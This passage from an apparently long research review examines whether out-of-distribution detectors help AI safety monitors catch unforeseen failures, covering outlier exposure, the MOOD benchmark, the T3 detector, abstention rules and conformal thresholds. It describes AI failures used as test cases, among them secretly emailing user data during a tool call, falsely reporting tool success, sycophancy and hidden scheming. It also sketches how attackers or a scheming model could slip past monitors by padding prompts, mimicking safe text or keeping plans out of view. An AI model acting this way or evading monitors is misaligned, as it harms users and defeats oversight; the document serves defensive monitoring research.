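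In the rerun, selection made little difference, and most of POEM's deficit seems to come from the choice of loss. Zhu's group fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, and on the two CIFAR tasks they also selected from a smaller pool than Ming's. So close outliers do help in some settings, but the advantage depends on the pool and the training procedure.

### What outlier exposure missed and what it cost

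Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure in 2025 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a collection of everyday photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most of the six collections of new categories, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from photographs. Even images this distant can be hard to reject, because they can lie in a direction that no training outlier covers, like the input at −10 in the earlier example.

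The training also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 categories by more than 10 percentage points when the images came from other collections or were altered with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Li's group attribute the drop to the loss, which trains the classifier to be unsure about such a wide range of images that it also becomes unsure about ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

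Other groups found little loss of accuracy. In Zhu's tests, ordinary outlier exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 94.5%. But those figures are for unaltered familiar images, so they don't measure any loss on altered ones. Li's group also found some loss on unaltered images, possibly because they trained from scratch with two outliers for every familiar image, while Zhu's group fine-tuned.

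Adding an "unseen" class to a classifier lets it flag unfamiliar inputs without relying on uncertainty about the label. Li and colleagues call this the most natural fix but doubt that it works in general. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 categories, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class, and tested it on the remaining categories. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar categories.

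The experiment used only two categories of outlier, so it is weak evidence of how often a detector trained with a pool of millions would fail. The measure of closeness is also rough. Li's group used a language model to compare category names, which puts "mouse" close to "keyboard" even though the pictures show the animal. But the failure on hamsters is consistent with a detector that learned what cups and skyscrapers look like rather than what makes an image unfamiliar. Li's group conclude that the examples in the extra class must represent the inputs the detector will later face. They consider this unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar situation is different.

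### Negative words for vision-language models

Recent work has applied the same idea to models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. A developer can give CLIP the names of the familiar categories and thousands of "negative" words for other things, then count an image as unfamiliar if it matches the negative words better. This takes no further training, but choosing the words raises the same difficulty as choosing outliers. An earlier method, NegLabel, picks words whose meanings seem far from the familiar names, but some of them still describe familiar categories.

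Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, correct for these false negatives without identifying them. They treat a large word list Q as a mixture in which a share τ of the words match familiar categories (P⁺) and the rest do not (P⁻). Rearranging the mixture gives

P⁻ = (Q − τP⁺) / (1 − τ).

Suppose a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one both have an average match of 3 with the word list, but the familiar one has an average match of 5 with words for familiar categories and the unfamiliar one has 1. If τ is 0.5, the estimated match with true negatives is (3 − 2.5)/0.5 = 1 for the familiar photograph and (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5 for the unfamiliar one. The correction therefore separates two photographs that have the same average match with the raw word list. The researchers have no sample of P⁺,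 so they approximate it by adding slight noise to CLIP's representations of the familiar names. They set τ by hand.

With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method lowered the average FPR95 from NegLabel's 25.4% to 22.4%. Replacing the dictionary database WordNet with a list of common English words had a much larger effect, raising the new method's average to 42.8%. Its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 54.9% on photographs of plants and animals, probably because few species names are common words, but hardly changed on photographs of places. Correcting the negatives helped with both lists, but it couldn't make up for missing words.

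### Outliers for a monitor

None of these image studies trained a monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't compare near outliers with far ones in their language experiments. The closest case is AdaptiveGuard, the guard model trained with jailbreaks as outliers, but it was also tested on jailbreaks. For monitors, near-boundary outliers probably help when they are labeled "unfamiliar" and later inputs resemble them. If a monitor is trained on requests about hacking office computers, outliers about hacking cars might help it flag a request about hacking a pacemaker as unfamiliar. They would help much less with a request about culturing a virus.

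The form of the loss matters more for a two-label monitor than for a classifier with a hundred labels, because the original loss would train the monitor to score outliers at 0.5, the same score it gives ambiguous familiar requests. Adding a third output for "unfamiliar" would distinguish outliers from ambiguous requests. An energy score would also do this if the monitor's two outputs can vary independently.

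A developer would also have to decide which differences should make an input count as unfamiliar. If the outliers included Welsh conversations, the monitor might stop judging Welsh requests correctly, much as Li's classifier lost accuracy on blurred photographs. Using a pool of real chatbot conversations as outliers would also be a problem, because many of them would be ordinary, familiar requests, like the near-copies in ATOM's pool.

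Every request is either harmful or harmless, so developers could label the outliers they collect that way, instead of as "unfamiliar", and train the monitor to tell which are harmful. The "unfamiliar" label makes more sense when nobody can judge the outliers reliably, or when the developer wants them to stand in for requests that nobody has collected yet.

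## Does a separate detector help a monitor catch unforeseen failures?

Feng and colleagues tested this by adding out-of-distribution detectors to guard models and counting how many more failures the combinations caught. In their main experiment, recall on unfamiliar failures rose from 31% to 39%. But the detectors barely helped with the failures the guard model was worst at catching, and they flagged nearly every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language.

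### Training a guard model to be ignorant

Researchers can't easily find a failure that is new to a released guard model such as Llama Guard, because its developers trained it on a very wide range of safety data. The developers would also probably add any new failure that researchers found to the next version's training set. Feng's group therefore trained its own guard models on a narrow dataset and tested them on known failures left out of that dataset. The group calls this benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

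The training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote replies at a chosen level of harmfulness, and another judged how harmful the replies were. The guard models started as pretrained language models, whose training data surely included text about hacking and deception. The group argues that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as safe mostly from later training, so leaving a type of failure out of that stage reasonably simulates an unforeseen one.

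Four of the seven held-out types have unfamiliar prompts. One consists of jailbreaks, including requests written in a simple cipher. Another consists of code with security holes. The other two involve software tools. In the "missing tools" conversations, the assistant typically invents a tool or claims that a failed call succeeded. In the "hidden tool calls" conversations, it secretly does something the user didn't ask for. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's data to someone before answering.

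The other three types pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies. The assistant flatters the user extravagantly (sycophancy), steers the user towards self-destructive behaviour (controlling), or writes out a hidden harmful plan before giving a friendly answer (scheming).

To check whether these failures were new, the group had a language model look for each type's defining feature in samples of the data. The model found the feature in over 90% of the relevant test conversations and in fewer than 3% of the guard models' training conversations, except for the controlling type, whose feature it found in 7.8% of them. The group attributes most of the matches in the training data to the language model's mistakes.

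### Adding the scores together

One detector measures perplexity, using a copy of the language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other computes the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations in the guard model and those of the safe training conversations. The group combined a detector with the guard model by adding their scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score.

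They set the threshold so that the combination flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They chose the largest λ that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at that threshold, so no unfamiliar conversations influenced the choice.

The choice of how to extract activations may also have favoured the distance score. The group compared six methods, and the published comparison uses the held-out failures. The method they adopted, which reads the guard model's activations at the last token, raised average recall on those failures from 31.3% to 38.1%, while the other five reached only 32% to 33%. There is good reason to expect the last token to work best, since the guard model gives its verdict there, but a developer facing truly unforeseen failures couldn't have run this comparison.

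These are the results for the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
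| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. The paper includes these in its averages, so it reports a rise from 38.8% to 45.7%. Without them, the rise is from 31.3% to 39.2%.

An ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models averaged 29.5% on the held-out failures, slightly worse than a single guard model. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so they disagreed too little to reveal that an input was unfamiliar.

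The group also asked instruction-tuned models to rate each conversation against a written set of principles. Most of these models caught nothing, because they occasionally gave familiar safe conversations very bad ratings, so keeping false alarms to 1% required an extremely strict threshold. The Gemma 2 9B version caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method on that model, but only 50.1% of familiar unsafe conversations.

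### Why some failures stayed invisible

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so it works best when many of them are surprising. Flattery is spread throughout a sycophantic reply, whereas a false claim about a tool may take only a few words. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprise (−log p) of 2. The average rises to 3 if half the tokens in a flattering reply have a surprise of 4, but only to 2.13 if 10 tokens in a 300-token tool conversation have a surprise of 6.

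Adding perplexity lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception. Tool calls and code follow rigid formats, which may make them easier to predict than ordinary conversation even when they are unfamiliar.

Feng and colleagues plotted activations from their largest Qwen2.5 guard model in two dimensions to see what the distance score was measuring. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near the same line, so the distance score added little to the guard model's verdict on them. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and the distance score brought the largest relative gains on these.

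Those relative gains started from near-zero recall, though. On the model in the plot, recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code, compared with 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. The plot explains why distance helps a little with code, but not why it still misses nearly all the insecure code.

Adding the two scores together may be part of the explanation. The group said it wanted to flag a conversation if it looked either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a sum, a confident "safe" verdict can cancel out a large distance. Suppose λ, the weight on distance, is 0.1 and the threshold is 8. A jailbreak with a guard score of 0 and a distance of 90 gets a total of 9, so the monitor flags it. Insecure code with a distance of 110 is more unfamiliar, but if its guard score is −5, its total is only 6 and the monitor misses it. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the allowed false alarms would then have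 to be split between the two scores.

The group also suggests that training may have erased relevant distinctions from the guard model's activations, much as fine-tuning erased differences of style in Chen's RoBERTa experiments. One of the assistant's insecure programs inserts a user-supplied value directly into a database command, which lets an attacker alter the command. If no training label depended on such details, the activations at the last token might barely reflect them.

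A detector that flags code as unfamiliar might flag secure programs as often as insecure ones. MOOD doesn't test unfamiliar but secure code, or unfamiliar but honest tool use, so higher recall on these failures could mean only that the detector flags code and tool use in general.

### Would a larger guard model do as well?

The paper reports that a small guard model with OOD detection outperforms one 20 times larger without it. This was true of the Qwen2.5 models, where the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors caught 29.9% of the held-out failures on average, compared with 28.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version alone. The lead came entirely from scheming, which the small model caught more often than the large one even without detectors (35.8% against 24.8%). On the other six failure types, the large model was slightly ahead.

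For Gemma 2, using a larger guard model raised recall more than adding detectors did. The 27-billion-parameter model averaged 32.9% recall alone, while the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 27.4% with both detectors. Adding both detectors to the larger model raised its recall by less than half a percentage point. Still, the detectors improved average recall for all six models, in most cases by 6 to 9 points, so they would help a developer who can't run a much larger guard model.

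### Would more varied training data do better?

Real guard models train on many more kinds of failure than the MOOD guard models, and that variety might by itself help them catch unforeseen ones. To test this, Feng's group trained guard models on the original data plus six of the seven held-out failure types, then tested them on the seventh.

For Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the omitted type rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a larger gain than the two detectors brought. The same was true of all six language models in the study. The improvement was uneven, with recall rising from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming but only from 0% to 1.9% on insecure code.

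Some of this gain reflects similarities among the seven types. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To distinguish the effect of similarity from that of variety, the group trained a separate guard model on each extra type and counted a failure as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, recall averaged 47.0% by this measure, not far below the 51.8% from training one model on all six types. The group concluded that variety helps with some new failures but not reliably.

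That comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six separate models could flag a different 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could raise false alarms on up to 6%. The single model trained on all six types did better on average while flagging only 1%.

The evidence favours collecting varied failures before adding a detector. The group didn't report how much a detector adds to a guard model already trained on varied failures, which is the case that matters most to developers. The near-total failure on insecure code shows that a detector would still have something to catch, although the detectors in this study didn't catch it either.

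### The cost in false alarms

The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar conversations. In the Swahili test, adding the distance score resulted in flags on 98.4% of 500 harmless conversations, compared with 10.9% when perplexity was added. The distance score had caught 1.8% of insecure programs, so it responded far more strongly to a change of language than to a dangerous failure.

Even a small amount of such traffic would erase most of the detectors' advantage. With both detectors, the monitor flagged 97.8% of the Swahili conversations. If 1% of a company's harmless traffic were equally unfamiliar, the overall false-alarm rate would roughly double, from 1% to 2%. The company could instead accept the same increase in false alarms by using the guard model alone with a lower threshold. At 2% false alarms on familiar conversations, the guard model's average recall, including familiar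 failures, was 44.1%, close to the 45.7% it reached with both detectors at 1%.

The distance score looks more useful at looser thresholds. When each system could flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, adding the score raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, no combination added more than about 2 points.

Feng and colleagues propose that developers check unfamiliar conversations and add the harmless ones to the detector's data. When they added 20 Swahili examples, the flag rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the benchmark stayed the same.

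Twenty examples among tens of thousands probably have such an effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, and a few extreme examples can greatly increase a small variance. Suppose Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the centre in one direction. If they make up 20 of 50,000 examples, a share of 0.0004, they add 0.0004 × 100² = 4 to a variance of 1. The squared distance then falls from 10,000 to about 10,000/5 = 2,000, and the distance from 100 to about 45. In the study, typical distances ranged from 50 to 100.

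Harmful Swahili conversations would lie in much the same direction, so the same arithmetic would apply to them. The group tested the remedy only on harmless conversations. If the guard model can't recognise harm in Swahili, the 20 examples would turn a monitor that stops nearly all Swahili conversations into one that lets most harmful ones through. A developer would need to check that the guard model can recognise harm in a new language before adding examples from it.

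### Modelling only safe text

A more radical approach is to do without the guard model. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) describe T3, a detector that trains only on safe prompts and flags any prompt that differs greatly from them as a threat. In principle, it needs no list of possible harms, so it won't miss a harm just because that harm is new.

T3 turns each prompt into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, reaching that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts, and records whether a new prompt lies inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts being tested with it, and records whether any reference prompts lie inside and what share of them do. Doing this with three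 embedding models gives twelve numbers per prompt. A final model, fitted to these numbers for safe prompts, scores how unusual the new prompt's combination of numbers is.

The main version trained on about 40,000 prompts from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that T3 and two guard models missed at thresholds that accept 95% of safe prompts:

| Harmful prompts | T3 | PolyGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
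|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2.0% | 53.2% | 70.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 64.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 87.6% | 72.7% | 93.7% |

The paper describes these figures as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But the numbers fit the opposite reading. In a test on 46 attacks, for example, the reported rate was 4.35%, or 2 of the 46.

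T3's best results, though impressive, don't show that it detects harm, because the safe and harmful examples mostly came from different collections, as they did for Wang's probes. T3 could separate OffensEval from Alpaca just by distinguishing social media posts from instructions, in which case it would also flag harmless posts.

The same problem affects the paper's claim that T3 works in other languages and specialised fields. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages and above 0.995 on harmful prompts about code and human resources. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful text differs from ordinary text in much the same way in every language. But a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would get an excellent score if all the Japanese test prompts were harmful. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in the new languages or fields, and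 MOOD's Swahili test shows that this rate can be high.

T3's scores also depend on which prompts are tested together, because two of its four statistics use a prompt's neighbours in the test batch. A large set of similar offensive posts gives each post close neighbours, whereas a real attack might arrive alone among ordinary requests. In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, the full detector missed fewer than 2% of harmful prompts, but it missed 21% to 35% without the two batch-dependent statistics.

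A fairer test took both its safe and harmful prompts from OR-Bench, the source of Karne's hard negatives. One version of T3 missed 22.2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 43.5% for DuoGuard, another guard model. T3 had trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's harmless prompts that look harmful. The group didn't train a version without them for this test, so the result doesn't show whether they helped.

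### Are harmful prompts atypical?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that an adversarial prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for ciphers and strings of odd characters, but much less so for a plainly worded question about how to hurt someone, and T3 missed most of HarmBench and BeaverTails. Requests reworded as stories need not contain unusual language either, and in Karne's experiments they often got past both Gemma and its guard models.

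The paper also offers proofs, but these assume that harmful prompts have a different distribution from safe ones. One result concerns coverage, the statistic that records whether any safe reference prompt lies inside a new prompt's ball. With enough data, and if safe and harmful prompts occupy the same region, the average coverage of harmful prompts approaches

1 − average of e^(−c·r),

where r is how common a prompt is among safe prompts relative to harmful ones, and c depends on k and the sizes of the two samples. If the two distributions match, r is always 1. With c = 1, average coverage is then 0.63. If half the harmful prompts have r = 0.5 and half have r = 1.5, it is 0.59. A large enough sample would reveal that difference, but coverage is either 0 or 1 for a single prompt, so it would say almost nothing about whether that prompt is harmful.

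Ganguly's group tested the premise on 46 attacks that disguise harmful requests as students' questions, and T3 flagged 44 of them. The group suggests that the harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. But the reference prompts came from Dolly, and the test included no harmless questions written in the same student style, so T3 may have flagged the attacks for their style alone.

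When the group instead tried to separate the preferred and rejected replies in HH-RLHF, T3 and every other method tested performed at about chance. They attribute this to the data, in which many preferred replies also contain toxic text and the paired replies are very similar. They conclude that a typicality detector works only when safe and harmful text occupy different regions, and recommend pairing it with a method that reasons about intent.

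Reading the model's reply may help when the prompt shows no sign of a problem. In *PROOD*, Tint argues that OOD methods struggle with superficially harmless prompts partly because they judge the prompt alone, and proposes a detector that examines the prompt and reply together. MOOD's detectors already read whole conversations, so they can respond to a sycophantic answer to an ordinary question.

### Attackers who adapt

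Neither MOOD nor the tests of T3 involved attackers who changed their prompts in response to the detector. The disguised student questions come closest, but their designers were trying to get past a model's refusals, not T3.

An adaptive attacker could lower a strange request's perplexity by padding it with ordinary text. Against T3, the attacker could rewrite the request in the style of the public instruction collections that define safe text for T3, and keep rewriting until one version got through.

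Some of MOOD's failures, such as sycophancy, involve no attacker and no attempt to evade a monitor, so the results may be a reasonable guide to them. The results are probably a worse guide to scheming. In MOOD's scheming conversations, the assistant writes its harmful plan in reasoning that the monitor can read, and the guard model with both detectors still missed almost half of these conversations. If a model kept its plan out of the text, a perplexity detector would have even less evidence of it.

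## What should a monitor do with an input it does not recognise?

A monitor that receives an unfamiliar input can block it, let it through, or abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case to a stronger check or a person. Abstaining takes time and money, so developers need a rule for when it is worth doing.

### Chow's rule

Chow's classic 1970 rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a missed harm has a loss of 100, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.2, and reviewers never make mistakes. If an input is harmful with probability p, the expected loss is 100p for allowing it, 1 − p for blocking it and 0.2 for reviewing it. The monitor should therefore allow the input if p is below 0.002, block it if p is above 0.8, and send it to review if p is in between. Without reviewers, the monitor would have to block everything above about 0.01, so review mainly saves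 harmless inputs that the monitor would otherwise block.

Chow's original rule assigns the same cost to every error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that, with two labels, the monitor then abstains when p is between c and 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review relative to that of an error. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs like those above.

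If c is 0.1, the review band runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and would have covered only about 5% of the harmless look-alikes that Shire and Kim tested. Moving the lower limit to 0.002 might add some that scored below 0.1, but the monitor would still block those that scored 0.9 or above.

The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as each falls on the correct side of the limits. A score of 0.92 leads to the same decision as a score of 0.99. But it is hard to check whether scores are accurate near a limit as low as 0.002. If the monitor is well calibrated, about two in 1,000 inputs with that score should be harmful, but a sample of 1,000 could easily contain zero or four by chance.

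*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has the exact probabilities in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Separate thresholds could help if a monitor's scores were consistently too low for one label, but they don't help with an unfamiliar input whose score is wrong by an unknown amount.

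In the earlier two-feature example, the probe trained on hard negatives scored a request to sabotage a machine at 0.0001. Under Chow's rule, the monitor allows this request because the expected loss from allowing it is 0.01, a twentieth of the loss from a review. The request is harmful, so the actual loss is 100. Setting the lower limit for review below 0.0001 would catch it, but in a real monitor that would probably also send a large share of ordinary traffic to review.

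### A second trigger

The score of 0.0001 is an estimate for familiar inputs with the same features, and it ignores the possibility that the input comes from somewhere else. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when both kinds of input can arrive. The classifier should abstain if

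a · (1 − p_max) + c_out · [ p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x|familiar) ] > c_in.

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely label, c_in is the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input, c_out is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one, and a = 1 − c_in − c_out is the penalty for misclassifying a familiar one. If c_out is zero, the likelihood ratio drops out, leaving Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, a is zero and the decision depends only on the ratio.

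Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.1, so a is 0.8. An ambiguous familiar request with a top probability of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.1 scores 0.32 + 0.01 = 0.33, so the monitor abstains. The sabotage request has a top probability of 0.9999, which makes the first term almost zero. But if it is 50 times as probable among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, the second term is 5 and the monitor abstains.

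A fixed confidence threshold cannot replace the second term, because a monitor can be equally confident about a familiar input and an unfamiliar one. One of the group's methods therefore combines any existing confidence score with any existing OOD score. This method performed competitively on image benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues also added two scores, but their sum let a confident "safe" verdict cancel a large distance. In the rule above, confidence can reduce the first term to zero but no further, so it can't cancel a large ratio.

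The rule does charge the same price for every unfamiliar input the classifier accepts, even if it classifies that input correctly. For a monitor, it seems better to estimate the harm directly. If w is the probability that an input is unfamiliar and q is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are harmful, the probability of harm is

(1 − w) · p + w · q.

With p at 0.0001 and the costs used earlier, a review is worthwhile once this exceeds 0.002. That requires w to be above 2% if a tenth of unfamiliar inputs are harmful, and above 19% if one in a hundred is. If fewer than one in 500 are harmful, a review isn't worthwhile even when the monitor is certain that the input is unfamiliar. The right threshold for an OOD score therefore depends heavily on q, which a developer will initially have to guess.

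### What abstention buys

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. The usual goal is to minimise errors among the inputs the classifier answers while limiting how many it rejects. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting risk, the error rate among answered inputs, against coverage, the share of inputs answered. Ideally, risk falls as coverage falls, because the classifier first rejects the inputs it is most likely to get wrong.

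Suppose a monitor judges ten familiar requests and gets only the two least confident ones wrong. Its risk is 20% at full coverage and zero at 80% coverage. Now add two unfamiliar harmful requests that the monitor confidently scores as harmless. At full coverage it gets 4 of 12 wrong, or 33%. If it answers only the four requests it is most confident about, which include both unfamiliar ones, it gets two wrong, so abstaining on the other eight raises its error rate to 50%.

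Abstention can also look more useful than it is, because any system makes fewer mistakes if it answers less often. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that withheld an AI agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor abstained on a third of the tasks and reduced the share of all tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. Abstaining at random just as often would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which tasks to abstain on.

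A stricter check of correctness removed even that advantage. The monitor abstained on 186 of the tasks that Gurram could verify, and the same agent without the monitor got 100 of those wrong. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random should have caught about 130 wrong answers. Variation between runs explains part of this shortfall, but the rule about numbers also misfired on numbered lists and dates.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs the same comparison. If it sends 3% of traffic to review, its developer should check whether those reviews find more harm than reviews of a random 3%.

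Two systems with the same accuracy can have very different curves. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, in which a system gives a verdict and states its confidence. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right on its own and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76% with human review, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The researchers chose each review policy on one set of cases and tested it on another, which guards against overfitting but not against a change in the kind of case that arrives.

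### When the reviewer can be wrong

The cost example assumed perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that they miss a fifth of harmful inputs. A review then costs 0.2 + 20p on average, because a fifth of the harm still gets through. Review is now cheapest only when p is between 0.0025 and about 0.04, instead of between 0.002 and 0.8. Allowing is cheapest below that range and blocking is cheapest above it. The monitor should therefore block an input with a 30% chance of being harmful, which it would have sent for review if reviewers were perfect.

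Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. The system trains on examples that include the reviewer's own decisions, so it can learn to hand over the cases where the reviewer is likely to do better and keep the rest. A monitor might learn that its reviewers are good at judging security questions but poor at judging chemistry.

This too depends on past examples. Nobody has records of how reviewers perform on a kind of input they have never seen, and an input that is unfamiliar to the monitor may also be hard for a person. An English-speaking reviewer who receives a request in Welsh may do no better than the monitor.

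### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer has 99 attacks that the monitor didn't train on and wants to catch at least 90% of future attacks. The developer sorts the attacks by score and sets the threshold at the 90th highest. If a new attack comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the top 90 and reaching the threshold. This holds for any score, even a badly calibrated one.

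The guarantee assumes that the old and new attacks are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but an attack of a new kind does not, so the guarantee doesn't cover the unfamiliar inputs that the detector is meant to catch.

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) apply the method to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. Conf-Guard updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold. For each calibration attack, the researchers record the first reply that complies with the harmful request. They choose the threshold so that the system stops the required share of attacks before the user sees such a reply.

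The paper combined an existing guard model's score with an outlier score, which is the average distance from the latest turn to the five most similar harmless turns in a reference set. It tested three methods: adding the two scores, ending the conversation when either crossed its own threshold, and ending it only when both did. With thresholds set to end 5% of harmless conversations, the best combination let through fewer attacks than any single guard model on five of six datasets.

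The gains were largest on the two datasets based on attacks written by people. On one, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.4% with the best guard model to 19.8% with the combination. On the other datasets, the combination gained at most two points or did slightly worse. The larger gains may be inflated, because the harmless conversations came from WildChat while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies to the attacks. An outlier score computed from the replies could partly reflect their source.

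When the calibration and test attacks came from the same dataset, the researchers found no violation of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and setting. They then used a dataset of attacks that a language model had written using 13 strategies, calibrating on ten strategies and testing on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but sometimes failed, for example with Llama Prompt Guard 2 as the guard model. This was a fairly mild change, since the new attacks were also multi-turn jailbreaks written by the same model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new jailbreak techniques can undermine the guarantee in practice.

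The guarantee also puts no limit on false alarms. A system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

Another kind of guarantee limits the error rate among accepted inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) develops one for question answering. The method looks for the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping a cautious estimate of the error rate below a chosen limit. For example, if a threshold accepts 1,000 calibration answers and 2% are wrong, the simpler of the paper's two formulas puts the true rate below 5.9% with 95% confidence, which meets a limit of 6% but not 5%. Comparing several thresholds requires a wider margin.

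This guarantee also needs exchangeable data, and it suits monitors less well because attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a monitor that accepts everything has an error rate of 0.1%, well within either limit. A guarantee about the share of attacks caught avoids this problem.

### Likely errors or unfamiliar inputs?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) disputes that a safety system should look for unfamiliar inputs at all. It argues that runtime monitors, which check a neural network's predictions and discard unsafe ones, should be judged by how well they discard wrong predictions. Experiments on popular datasets suggest that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on this task doesn't show which one is best at catching errors.

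The film-review classifier described earlier shows why the two goals differ. It classified reviews of businesses as accurately as film reviews, so abstaining on every business review would have created a lot of work and prevented very few errors. A classifier can also get familiar inputs wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss those errors.

The best reply is that a system needs examples of a monitor's mistakes to learn to recognise them, and there are no examples of a failure that nobody has foreseen. The sabotage request doesn't resemble any past mistake, and the monitor is confident about it, so the request's unfamiliarity may be the only warning. But a detector can miss that too, as the detectors did with nearly all the insecure code in Feng and colleagues' benchmark.

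Guérin and colleagues seem right that the whole system should be judged by how much harm it stops for a given amount of review, which a high AUROC for unfamiliar inputs doesn't establish. But unfamiliarity can still help the system decide what to review, because the value of a review in the formula above depends on both w, the chance that the input is unfamiliar, and q, the chance that an unfamiliar input is harmful. Their objection is, in effect, that researchers measure w and don't account for q.

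A developer can estimate q by reviewing a random sample of flagged inputs, but ruling out a small risk takes many reviews. If 300 unfamiliar inputs are all harmless, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of such inputs are harmful. Showing that the share is below 0.2%, the point at which reviews stop being worthwhile, would take about 1,500 harmless results in a row. The estimate would still apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar input in the sample.

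### Choosing a response

Blocking every unfamiliar input is the safest option if harm is likely and hard to undo, but it is also the hardest on users. As Shire and Kim point out, a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing, but an input the detector blocks never reaches the model. The developer also doesn't learn whether a blocked input was harmful unless someone looks at it later.

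Allowing the input and logging it does not inconvenience users and gives the developer a sample for estimating q. This makes sense for harms that build up slowly, such as flattery over many conversations, because the developer has time to react, but it does little against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

Sending the input to a stronger model costs less than sending it to a person and can be done before the reply. It helps only if the stronger model is better at classifying the input. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many attacks disguised as stories as the preferred probe. But a larger model trained on similar safety data may miss the same inputs as the monitor.

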